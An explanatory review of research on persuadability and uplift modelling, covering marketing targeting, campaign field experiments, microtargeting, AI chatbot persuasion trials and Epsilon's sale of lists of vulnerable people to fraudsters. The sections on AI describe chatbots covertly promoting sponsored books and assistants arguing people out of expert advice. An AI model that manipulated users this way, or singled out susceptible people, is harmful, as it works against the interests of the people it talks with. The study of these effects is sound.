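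Matz and colleagues argued in *Reply to Eckles et al.* that such algorithms could threaten field studies in general, but were unlikely to explain the pattern of their results. A later study, *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, found signs that the advertising system of Facebook's owner, Meta, had not distributed the study's adverts at random either. Matching may still have worked in the 2017 campaigns, but the 50% figure is weaker evidence than a result from a trial that randomised who saw which advert.

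### What raises or lowers the gain

The value of choosing customers depends on what the company would otherwise do. If messages are cheap, the alternative is to contact everyone, and if they are expensive, it is to contact nobody. The table shows the profit per user in the login example at different costs, if each extra sign-up is worth £10:

| Cost per message | Profit from contacting everyone | Best choice of groups | Profit from that choice | Gain over the better of everyone and nobody |
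|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0p | 23.3p | A and B | 30.0p | 6.7p |
| 5p | 18.3p | A and B | 26.7p | 8.3p |
| 25p | −1.7p | A | 18.3p | 18.3p |
| 50p | −26.7p | A | 10.0p | 10.0p |
| 80p | −56.7p | None | 0p | 0p |

Targeting helps most when the average message roughly pays for itself, because treating everyone the same then either wastes money on many people or misses many who would respond. This helps explain why targeting suits catalogues better than emails.

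When messages are free, all of the gain from targeting comes from leaving out sleeping dogs. They seem to be rare when the message is a simple reminder, and fewer than 1% of the phone company's customers were clearly less responsive than their circumstances would predict. But the texts tended to reduce spending among its heaviest users, probably because free credit replaced minutes they would have bought. Offers to customers who are thinking of leaving are riskier, as the plan recommendations were.

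When the average effect is large, leaving people out loses more of the benefit. Even with the best rule for choosing whom to remind, reminding only half the students would have lost a quarter of the benefit. When the average effect is close to zero, as it was for the phone company's texts, there is little to lose by contacting fewer people, but differences in how people respond can be harder to detect.

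The company also has to pay for the trial. For the login company, sending 15,000 messages at 50p each would cost £7,500, and the 350 extra sign-ups would bring in £3,500. With a gain of 10p per user, the company would have to apply the scores to another 40,000 users to recover the £4,000 difference. A working paper by Yi-Wen Chen proposes reducing this cost by running the trial mainly on customers for whom a wrong decision would lose the most money. In two applications, this matched the results of other methods with up to 97% fewer people in the trial.

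## What campaigns found when they looked for persuadable voters

Campaigns look for persuadable voters, much as companies look for persuadable customers, because visiting someone who has already decided wastes a volunteer's time. But ballots are secret, so a campaign can't see whether its message changed anyone's vote. It has to rely on surveys, and a change of opinion measured in a survey may not last until election day.

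*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In all 49, real campaigns chose which voters to approach and what to tell them. For most of the new studies, a national canvassing organisation first recruited voters to an online survey. Its canvassers then visited these voters with either a political message or a placebo, and the organisation surveyed everyone who had come to the door. Leaving out people the canvassers never reached made the results much more precise.

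Within two months of a general election, a visit or phone call moved vote choice by an average of 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). Letters, leaflets and adverts moved it by 0.28 points. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The first average includes the Wisconsin trial, in which canvassing may have reduced support for Obama.

Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the canvassers' poor results, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. In experiments on ballot measures, where people vote on a policy, campaign contact moved votes by 3.2 points on average. Voters in both kinds of contest can't just follow their party's label. Kalla and Broockman think that most people vote by party label in a general election, and that by the autumn voters have already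 heard the arguments they care about.

Some voters could be persuadable even if the average effect is close to zero. If a visit moved 6% of voters by 10 points and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.6 points, and a campaign that could identify the 6% would get a much larger effect per visit by visiting only them. But Kalla and Broockman found no type of voter who was reliably easier to move. Even people who called themselves independents showed no consistent effect, whether or not the analysis included those who lean towards a party.

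These comparisons could have missed moderate differences. Even when the organisation's late-campaign trials were pooled, they could reliably detect only differences of more than 5 points between the effects in two halves of the sample.

### Effects that fade before the vote

Campaigns can move opinion months before an election. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that measured the same kind of contact at different times, two of them their own. The table shows the effects on support, in percentage points:

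| Contact | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative elections | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television adverts, race for governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislative special election, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not measured |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. The effect of the television adverts disappeared within a week. Some of the late estimates are imprecise, so the evidence that late contact fails is weaker than the evidence that early effects fade. The late mailing, for example, may have worked as well as the early one.

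A persuadability score built from an early trial may therefore correctly identify people who respond to a message in June but no longer respond to it in November.

### Three possible exceptions

Kalla and Broockman describe three cases in which a campaign seems to have found persuadable voters close to a general election. In one, an abortion-rights group surveyed Oregon voters before the 2008 US Senate election. Many who supported abortion rights did not realise that the Republican senator did not consistently agree with them. The group sent a mailing about his record only to respondents who supported abortion rights. The mailing corrected their beliefs and moved their votes by about 3.9 points (confidence interval 1.2 to 6.6).

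The survey identified people who would care about the information and let the group avoid opponents of abortion, who might have liked the senator more after reading the mailing. The group did not need an uplift model because it had good reason to expect who would respond. But most voters don't answer surveys, so a campaign can use this method on only a small part of the electorate.

In the second case, in North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers about the Republican governor's support for HB2, an unpopular law that banned transgender people from using the bathrooms of the gender they identified with. The flyers argued that the law had cost the state billions of dollars, and endorsed the governor's Democratic opponent. In a randomised trial, black voters appeared to move towards the Democrat and white voters away from him. The canvassing organisation had not expected this, and removed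 many white voters from its lists.

A later survey found the same pattern, and the change of audience made it more likely that the flyers helped the Democrat overall. But some people may have answered the survey at home with the flyer in front of them, which they would not have had in the voting booth. Many campaigns could not copy the method because only some states record race on the voter roll.

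In Ohio, also in 2016, the organisation's first trial found no significant effect on the presidential vote. The organisation used the results to estimate which voters were most persuadable and sent its canvassers to them. Support for Hillary Clinton then rose by about 2.8 points more among the people they reached than among comparable people they did not. This comparison was not randomised, so it assumes that the two groups' opinions would have changed by the same amount without the canvassing.

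Kalla and Broockman also made the same comparison for the Senate race in Ohio and both races in North Carolina, and none of those three effects was significant. If the canvassing had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one significant result almost one time in five. The four effects average 0.9 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

Kalla and Broockman warn that all three exceptions may be statistical flukes. If they are real, they depended on unusual candidates and extensive work to find the right voters. In North Carolina and Ohio, the organisation had to run an expensive trial during the same election because it could not have predicted from its records who would respond.

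### The case that people respond alike

A simpler explanation for small average effects might be that a political message moves nearly everyone a little. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week they showed some people that week's campaign adverts and others an advert for car insurance. The campaign adverts moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

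Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. These results rule out very large differences, such as adverts moving independents by 10 points and nobody else. But the estimated difference between independents and Republicans in the effect on voting intentions was 0.9 points, with a margin of error of almost 4 points either way. Independents could be several times as responsive as Republicans without the experiments detecting it.

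A comparison of a few traits can also miss persuadable people who differ in some other way. Suppose the adverts moved one in ten members of each party by 7 points and had no effect on the others. The average effect would be 0.7 points in every party, so comparing parties would show no difference. A campaign could find the responsive tenth only if its records included a trait that distinguished them.

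Coppock makes a broader argument in *Persuasion in Parallel*, using experiments on many policy issues. The weak form of his hypothesis is that information does not push some people towards a view and others away from it. None of his experiments found that kind of backlash, which suggests that policy arguments have few sleeping dogs. He accepts that the strong form, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is false, because a large enough experiment will find some difference.

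Coppock's hypothesis excludes messages about which side a party or group is on, which he agrees can move Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. The white voters in North Carolina are therefore not a counterexample, because the flyers endorsed a party's candidate. The exclusion also covers much of what campaigns send.

Effects that Coppock calls parallel can still differ enough to matter to a campaign. In the online version of his flat-tax experiment, the article moved Republicans by 1.13 points on the seven-point scale and Democrats by 0.54. Ten days later, Republicans had kept 80% of the change and Democrats 58%, so the remaining effect was almost three times as large among Republicans. A campaign for the flat tax that could reach only half the population would do better to start with Republicans.

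Several political scientists discussed Coppock's book in Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*. John Sides asked whether "parallel" still fits when one party moves two or three times as far as the other. Jamie Druckman pointed out that Coppock had not examined targeted messages, or differences in people's ability and motivation to think about an argument. Coppock's evidence against backlash is therefore stronger than his evidence against the effectiveness of targeting.

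### The Obama campaign's persuasion score

Barack Obama's 2012 campaign used a large randomised trial to build a persuadability score, as the theory of uplift modelling recommends. Nickerson's *Persuasion and Persistence* describes how the campaign paired similar voters in 19 states and picked one of each pair at random for a phone call. Between late January and late February, volunteers tried almost 350,000 numbers and completed about 55,000 calls.

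A few days after each attempt, a survey firm phoned both members of the pair. Among people who named a candidate, 48.1% of those assigned a call chose Obama over Mitt Romney, compared with 46.0% of those not assigned one. Only 38% of the surveyed people assigned a call had spoken to a volunteer, so a completed call raised Obama's support by about 5 percentage points.

When the campaign surveyed some of these people again 6 to 10 weeks after the calls, about 80% of the effect remained. But few people answered, so the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to all of it. The effect had disappeared after 12 to 16 weeks, five months before the election.

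The campaign's analysts used the trial to model which voters had responded most to the calls, and the campaign used the resulting score to guide its television, online and door-to-door campaigning. Nickerson writes that the campaign validated the score in several ways, most obviously by finding that high scorers more often told pollsters they were undecided. But that finding does not show whether new calls would persuade high scorers more than low scorers.

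The trial was also too small to reliably detect a difference in effect between two halves of the sample unless that difference was at least about 4.5 points, more than twice the average gap of 2.1 points. The score may still have been useful, but the evidence Nickerson reports doesn't establish that. The score would also have measured the response to a volunteer's call, which may be a poor guide to who responds to a television advert.

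### Matching adverts to voters

Campaigns can also use personal data to choose which advert each person sees. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this in 2022, as MIT News reported in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They showed more than 23,000 people various adverts about either an immigration bill or universal basic income, then used the results to choose adverts for 5,000 others. In a campaign on a single issue, matching the advert to one trait, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the advert that worked best overall.

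Matching on up to four traits gave no further benefit. The most useful trait may already have accounted for most of the differences, or the researchers may have had too little data to learn how traits combine. The gain varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a different kind of campaign. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that messages GPT-4 tailored to people's traits had no advantage over its best general message.

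*Does Microtargeting Work?*, by Jacobs-Harukawa, found a larger effect among people who supported neither party and had not yet voted. On 28 October 2020, six days before the US presidential election, 1,416 people each watched one of five adverts against Joe Biden, chosen at random. A model trained on their answers then picked the most promising advert for each of another 845 people. Matching adverts to people in this way raised the share of this non-partisan group who disliked Biden by 8.7 points and lowered the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points. It had no significant effect on Democrats or Republicans, or on average.

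Jacobs-Harukawa calculated that an effect this large could have changed the result in Arizona, but there are several reasons for doubt. The finding comes from 586 people, and the effect was significant in only two of nine combinations of party and outcome. The effect on voting intentions was not significant under a different statistical model. The people who saw matched adverts took the survey after everyone else, so the assignment was not random, although the two groups had similar recorded features and the switch took less than an hour. Since everyone saw an advert against Biden, the experiment can't show which people were persuadable.

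Researchers still disagree about how well matching works. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) describes its benefits as well established. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* also reports that fitting political adverts to people's personalities works, but the effects were small and were measured by asking people how persuasive they found the adverts. Such ratings are weak evidence, since Nai and colleagues found that people's opinion of an argument is a poor guide to whether it persuades them.

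Much of the public concern about matching messages to voters comes from the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. After the 2016 US election, it became widely known that the firm had used Facebook data to target voters with tailored messages. MIT News notes that it is much less clear whether the messages worked. Misusing personal data is serious even if the messages had no effect, but it is not evidence that they changed votes. Trials of political advertising suggest much smaller effects than the firm's reputation for swaying elections implies.

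### Whether adverts change who votes

A campaign can also gain if its adverts bring out its own supporters or discourage its opponent's. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues tested this in the 2020 presidential election with Acronym, a left-leaning organisation (*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*). Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on online adverts against Donald Trump in five battleground states. People in the advertising group saw an average of 754 adverts, while a randomly chosen comparison group saw none of Acronym's.

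Acronym regarded all 2 million people as persuadable because models gave them middling scores for supporting Trump and likelihood of voting, and low scores for attention to politics or education. None of these scores estimates how a person responds to a message. The adverts had no detectable effect on average turnout, but they raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump.

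The 0.7-point difference only just reached statistical significance. Aggarwal and colleagues had planned to compare registered party members, but party registration was missing for 72% of the sample, so they also compared people by estimated support for Trump. They had no data on how people voted, so they could not tell whether the Trump supporters who stayed at home had changed their minds about him or just lost enthusiasm.

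Kim, Dahlke and colleagues report much larger differences in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026). With participants' consent, they recorded the Facebook adverts that people saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, then checked official voting records. Some adverts, including ones from a Russian operation, urged people to boycott the election or gave false information about voting. People who saw such adverts were 1.9 percentage points less likely to vote than similar people who did not. The gap was 17.3 points among non-white voters in battleground-state counties where minorities made up most of the population.

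The advertisers chose whom to reach rather than randomising, and they may have chosen people who were already less likely to vote. Kim and colleagues adjusted for 35 characteristics, including past voting, but people who saw the suppression adverts did not differ significantly in turnout from people who saw no political adverts. A 17-point effect from a few adverts would be extraordinary when hundreds of Acronym's adverts made a difference of less than 1 point, even though an advert that tells people not to vote may well affect turnout more than one that criticises a candidate.

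The evidence about whom the advertisers targeted is stronger. Non-white voters in these counties received more of the suppression adverts than other people did, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for income, education and party. The attempts have continued. A few months before the 2024 election, the US Department of Justice seized websites and other online outlets belonging to a Russian operation that tried to reduce turnout in swing states. The seizures are evidence of the operation's aim, but they don't show how many people it kept from voting.

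### Testing messages instead of sorting people

Campaigns may gain more by finding a better advert than a better audience. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through the testing company Swayable. About 500,000 people watched one of 617 adverts or an unrelated public-service video, then answered questions about the candidates. The analysis included every relevant experiment in the company's archive, so no campaign could withhold unfavourable results.

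| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation between adverts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The effects of adverts differ little in absolute terms, but their standard deviation is on average about half the size of the typical effect. If a campaign made five adverts and could identify the best one perfectly, that advert should persuade roughly 60% more people than an average one. Real tests are noisy, so the advert that scores best is partly lucky and the true gain is smaller.

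Neither experts' theories nor campaigners' rules of thumb reliably predicted which adverts would work. Hewitt and colleagues checked features such as a negative tone, emotional appeals and facts about policy, and found that those associated with success in 2018 often were not in 2020. A campaign therefore has to test its own adverts during the election in which it will use them.

Detecting a difference between the effects of two adverts takes a quarter as many people as detecting an equally large difference in how two halves of the population respond to one advert. Testing adverts also requires no personal data about the people who will eventually see them, and the campaign can show the winning advert to everyone.

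Personalisation may add little by comparison. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford looked at a set of personality-matched adverts and found that the differences between them were far larger than the effect of matching them to people.

Sorting people can still be useful. Hewitt and colleagues found that adverts moved independents somewhat more than partisans, a difference that Kalla and Broockman's field studies and the 2016 advert experiments had not detected. The Swayable archive they used covers far more people, so it could reveal smaller differences. However, its surveys measured opinions right after people watched an advert, and the difference may not last until election day.

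The archive's surveys probably also overstate the effect of adverts in real campaigns, where people can look away. Hewitt and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a typical advertising campaign spends $200 for each vote it gains. They also assumed that the strongest adverts keep their relative advantage outside the survey. On those assumptions, a Senate campaign should spend 10 to 13% of its media budget on making and testing alternative adverts.

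Many campaigns already test their adverts. Swayable worked on 20 of the 36 closest races for the House of Representatives in 2022, up from 6 of 30 in 2018. The benefits go mostly to rich campaigns, because a more persuasive advert is worth little to a candidate who can't afford to show it to many voters.

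## How far people differ in their response to persuasive AI

Conversations with AI change people's opinions much more than campaign adverts do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 76,977 people in the UK, in which language models argued for one side of a political issue. One version of GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

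*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI does better than skilled human persuaders, in experiments covering 18,978 conversations. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, conversations about policy moved people about 14 points further when the persuader was AI and 8 points further when it was an elite competitive debater. About 2 points of AI's effect remained 5 to 10 months later.

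The effect can be much smaller in a national election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that supported one of the two main candidates. Afterward, the two groups' preferences differed by 10 points in Canada and Poland, but by only 3 in the United States. Each AI probably accounted for about half of the gap.

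A large average effect leaves more room for people to differ and makes the differences easier to detect. If half of a sample responds twice as strongly as the other half, a trial needs only a hundredth as many people to detect that difference when the average effect is ten times larger and the noise is the same. But a large average effect could also come from everyone moving by the same 10 points, in which case no one would be more persuadable than anyone else.

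### Where people start

People's responses differ most clearly with what they thought and knew about the issue before the conversation. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics changed the size of AI's lead over human persuaders, and only two clearly did. The lead was 8.7 points among people who began with fairly low agreement and 3.7 among those who began with fairly high agreement. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

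Part of the difference in how people respond is arithmetic, since someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points. A larger AI lead over human persuaders also doesn't mean that a group is more persuadable. If AI moves one group by 20 points and humans move it by 15, AI's lead is 5 points. If AI moves another group by 10 points and humans move it by 3, AI's lead is 7 points, even though that group is less persuadable.

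Lin and colleagues compared some groups with a control in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. AI raised support for the measure by 14.8 points among 99 strong opponents and lowered it by 5.6 points among 209 strong supporters. Both groups had plenty of room to move, so their starting positions don't explain the gap. The supporters may have been harder to persuade, or the arguments for legalisation may have been better than those against it.

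Who responds also depends on the outcome being measured. In the US election experiment, AI changed candidate preferences mainly among people who supported the other candidate, but it raised the stated likelihood of voting mainly among people who already supported the candidate it promoted. Among Trump supporters, the pro-Trump AI raised that likelihood relative to the pro-Harris AI by 4.0 points for those who weren't already certain to vote and by 0.8 points for those who were. A list of people likely to switch candidates would therefore leave out many people the AI could encourage to vote.

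### What the Talk2AI result can mean

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about differences between people. They analysed the *Talk2AI* dataset, in which 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with a language model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants used a 100-point slider to rate how much it had changed their views.

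The researchers trained a forest of decision trees to predict these ratings from people's characteristics and features of the conversations. Its predictions accounted for 34% of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.34). The typical error was 25 points, compared with about 31 for predicting the average rating every time. People tended to report more change if they trusted language models, were agreeable or extraverted, or had a high need for cognition.

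Talk2AI's R² measures how well the model predicts what people say about being influenced. The study had no control group, so its R² can't measure how much the effect of AI varies between people. People who trust AI might give higher ratings after any conversation with it, whether or not it changed their views.

The models may not have been arguing to change anyone's mind, since they were instructed to point out fallacies in the user's arguments and keep to the subject, not to argue for a side. Carrillo and colleagues advise treating the ratings as a measure of how influenced people felt rather than of lasting changes in belief. Most people who began firmly convinced of their original arguments remained so throughout the four weeks.

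A second analysis suggests that people do differ consistently in their ratings. The measured features explained 17% of the variation, and allowing each person to have a different baseline raised this to 55%. However, some people may just push a slider further to the right than others. The final dataset also includes only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered, and those who complete four ten-turn conversations with an AI may respond to it differently from those who give up.

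### Trust in AI and familiarity with it

The election experiments are better evidence about trust, because the candidate the AI supported was randomly assigned. Lin and colleagues used causal forests to look for differences in the AI's effect across people. In Canada, general trust in AI was the most important of 19 characteristics, and effects were larger among people with more trust. In Poland, the forest also included trust in AI, but age was the most important characteristic, and effects were smaller among older people.

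These analyses were exploratory. A characteristic counts as important if the forest often uses it to divide people, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether the effect differs between groups. The Canadian forest used only the 766 people who talked with the standard version of the AI. A trial of that size could reliably detect a difference in effect between two halves of the sample only if the difference were at least about 7 points, and the average effect was 10.

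How much people trust an AI assistant also doesn't always match how much it influences them. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to decide whether to approve a budget for an imaginary city's flood barriers. Participants read a recommendation from experts, then talked with an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. Depending on the assistant's style, 54 to 60% of the people who initially approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

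People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI trusted the assistant's competence less, yet were more likely to decide in line with its arguments. But their confidence in the experts did not fall detectably more than other people's.

Everyone in this experiment talked with the assistant, so some who changed their decision might have done so without it. Self-rated familiarity with AI may also reflect confidence more than knowledge. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people who did worse on an objective test of AI literacy were more receptive to AI. Finding out whether teaching people about AI protects them would require a trial of the teaching itself.

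### Which traits replicate

Few traits have the same relationship with persuasion in every study. The table includes earlier findings by Jones and colleagues, whose chatbot argued for answers to reasoning questions, and by Fan and colleagues, who tested whether people would do what a chatbot urged.

| Trait | Linked to more influence | Linked to less influence | No clear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Carrillo and colleagues; Lin and colleagues (Canada); Yazan and colleagues (trust in its competence) | Yazan and colleagues (emotional trust, for confidence in experts) | Fan and colleagues |
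| Need for cognition | Carrillo and colleagues | Jones and colleagues | |
| Agreeableness | Carrillo and colleagues | Yazan and colleagues (decisions) | Yazan and colleagues (confidence in experts) |
| Extraversion | Carrillo and colleagues | | Yazan and colleagues |
| Self-rated familiarity with AI | Yazan and colleagues (decisions) | | Fan and colleagues; Yazan and colleagues (confidence in experts) |
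| Older age | | Lin and colleagues (Poland) | Carrillo and colleagues |

Trust in AI is the predictor of persuasion that comes closest to replicating. But only the Canadian result compares people who heard different arguments, and Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the conversation, so being persuaded might have raised it.

Need for cognition and agreeableness are each linked to greater persuadability in one study and lower persuadability in another, perhaps because the tasks differed. People who enjoy thinking may catch mistakes in a reasoning problem, but also engage more with a discussion about climate change. Agreeable people may defer to whoever seems to have authority, and the flood-barrier experiment set the AI against experts who had spoken first. Both explanations are guesses. A company that applied a list of susceptible personality types from Talk2AI to a different kind of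 advice could easily rank people in the wrong order.

### When people move during a conversation

Most trials measure opinion only before and after a conversation, but Moore and colleagues also asked people for their opinion after every message from the AI. They clustered 84 people into two groups by how their answers changed. The 44 people in one group moved by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 moved by an average of 0.44, mostly early in the conversation, then drifted part of the way back.

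This is weak evidence that there are two types of people. The method divides any set of people into as many groups as the researchers request, even if responses vary smoothly from small to large. Participants also discussed different claims and read differently worded arguments, and the messages to those who changed their views more contained more emotional appeals. Someone who barely changed their view might have changed it much more if they had discussed a different claim.

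Measuring persuadability after only the first few messages would overstate the effect on people who later drift back toward their original opinion. It could also rank someone who reacts quickly above someone who changes their mind slowly but permanently.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

Persuasion can be even stronger when people start with no firm preference. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and varied how the search engine or chatbot promoted them. The last column shows how well people identified the sponsored books, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

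| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The persuasion affected people's choices far more than the chat format did. Warnings and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. The chatbot was less persuasive when it concealed its aim, but it still steered many people towards sponsored books. People who got a sales pitch were about as likely as others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so they probably weren't choosing it just to please the chatbot.

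Trying to persuade shoppers raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points compared with listing sponsored books first. Persuadables are people who would choose a sponsored book with the sales pitch but not without it. By Kallus's limits, between 34% and 61% of shoppers were persuadables, so at least 39% were not. If the pitch put nobody off, it persuaded 47% of those who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. People clearly responded differently, but these figures can't show who the persuadables were or whether a company could have identified them beforehand.

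Salvi and colleagues suggest testing whether AI literacy, the type of product and the amount of money at stake change the effect. Little is at stake with books, since a bad choice wastes a few dollars and some reading time. People might resist more when choosing a pension, or they might rely more on the chatbot because they understand the options less.

### Differences between subjects and countries

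The same model can be more persuasive on one subject than on another. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Some participants talked with the model about public policy, investments or food supplements, while others read cards that favoured one side. Compared with the cards, the model had the largest effect on investment decisions, a smaller one on policy and the smallest on health.

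In one health comparison, the cards strengthened people's existing preferences more often than the model did. These cards presented favourable and critical reviews, supposedly from focus groups, and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable when it discussed health. The model's weak result may reflect good cards or its own poor performance rather than a special resistance to health advice.

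Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or give up money, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. But these comparisons combine people who talked with the AI and people who read the cards. Suppose 50% of Indian participants and 30% of British ones sign a petition after reading the cards, and the AI adds 10 points in each country. The overall rates would differ greatly between the two countries, but the AI's effect would be the same. Akbulut and colleagues are right that results from one country may not apply in another, but their tests do not show where people are easier to persuade.

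### Why fitting the argument to the person adds little

AI systems can tailor their arguments to what they know about a person, but in most of these trials doing so made little difference. In their 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine demographic and political details as well. They also trained models on such information. Personalisation raised the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive.

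The Polish election experiment also suggests that personalisation matters less than facts. Removing personalisation reduced the gap between the two AIs' effects, which was about 10 points, by 1.6 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Telling the AIs not to use facts reduced the gap by 7.7 points.

Personalisation can even make an assistant less persuasive. In the flood-barrier experiment, explaining the arguments through the person's work or hobbies lowered the neutral assistant's persuasiveness by about 7 points. Adding compliments and emojis without the personal references had a similar effect. An assistant that did both was about as persuasive as one that did neither.

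Some earlier studies found larger benefits from personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and others in which AI messages tailored to people's psychological profiles persuaded more than generic ones. Carrillo and colleagues report that GPT-4, when given basic facts about its debate opponents, raised the odds of a change of opinion by 81.7% relative to human persuaders. But that figure compares a personalised AI with people, so it doesn't measure how much the personal details added.

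One possible reason for the small gains is that a conversation is already partly personal. People raise their own objections and the AI answers them, so even an AI with no profile can learn what worries someone from their messages. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, though a conversation also gives it more time to present information.

The amount of information may matter more than how well it fits the person. In the contest with experts, AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. If giving many relevant facts works best for almost everyone, a profile of the user adds little. References to someone's hobby may also distract from the facts.

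The bookshop trial may be an exception. Chatbots were more successful when they linked the sponsored books, but not the alternatives, to the reader's tastes. However, the chatbots chose when to do this, and they may have done it more with readers who were already interested. Taste also matters more for novels than for most policies. Criticising the other books or describing them flatly was more strongly associated with success than personalisation was.

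### Choosing whom to approach is a different question

None of this settles how much an operator could gain by choosing whom an AI talks to, because some people may respond more strongly than others even if the same argument works best for everyone.

Suppose a factual argument moves half the population by 18 points and the other half by 2, and a personalised version adds half a point for everyone. Personalising would raise the average effect from 10 points to 10.5. Talking only to the responsive half, with the original argument, would raise the average effect per conversation to 18. But if the factual argument moved everyone by 10 points, choosing an audience would not increase the effect. A trial that only compared the two versions of the argument would get the same result in both cases.

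An extra AI conversation costs little to produce, but people's attention is scarce. The policy conversations in the contest with experts lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid volunteers. A campaign that could get only a few thousand strangers to chat for that long would have a strong reason to choose them carefully. An assistant that already talks with millions of people would have less reason to be selective, unless its arguments put some of them off.

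To answer the question, researchers would need to fit an uplift model to data from a large trial with a control group. The 2025 trials had tens of thousands of participants, which would be enough to look for fairly small differences between people. If the β₂ test showed that the model had found real differences, researchers could calculate how much choosing the audience would add and compare it with the 0.43 points from personalisation.

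## How knowledge of susceptibility has been used against people

Fraudsters were buying lists of responsive people long before they could use AI to talk to them. In the best-documented case, Epsilon, one of the largest marketing companies in the world, sold data on more than 30 million Americans to clients who ran postal frauds, and some of its staff knew what those clients were doing. A company can also profit from people's weaknesses without identifying who has them, and a language model can learn to single out vulnerable users even if nobody asks it to.

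### Epsilon's lists of "opportunity seekers"

Epsilon served about 2,000 clients at a time and held records of their dealings with consumers. Its models combined one client's records with those of others to pick out people likely to respond to a mailing. The US Department of Justice's *Information* (2021), the formal criminal charge against the company, concerns a small unit that sold lists of such people to fraudulent clients from 2008 to 2017. Some of these clients sent letters that appeared to come from a psychic who had seen a vision about the recipient. Others told thousands of people that they had each won a large prize and only needed to pay a small processing fee. People who paid got nothing of value.

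Many of the recipients, whom Epsilon's staff called "opportunity seekers", were elderly. Their details came from other frauds and from legitimate businesses and charities with many elderly customers or members, so giving to a charity could put a person on a fraudster's list. Epsilon also used records from the frauds to build better lists for its honest clients.

The models predicted who would respond to a letter rather than how much it would change their behaviour. For these frauds the two were almost the same, because hardly anyone sends money to a psychic who has not written to them. A list of likely responders is therefore also a list of persuadables. This lets a fraudster get a useful estimate without a randomised trial, whereas a health service choosing whom to remind about a vaccination usually needs one.

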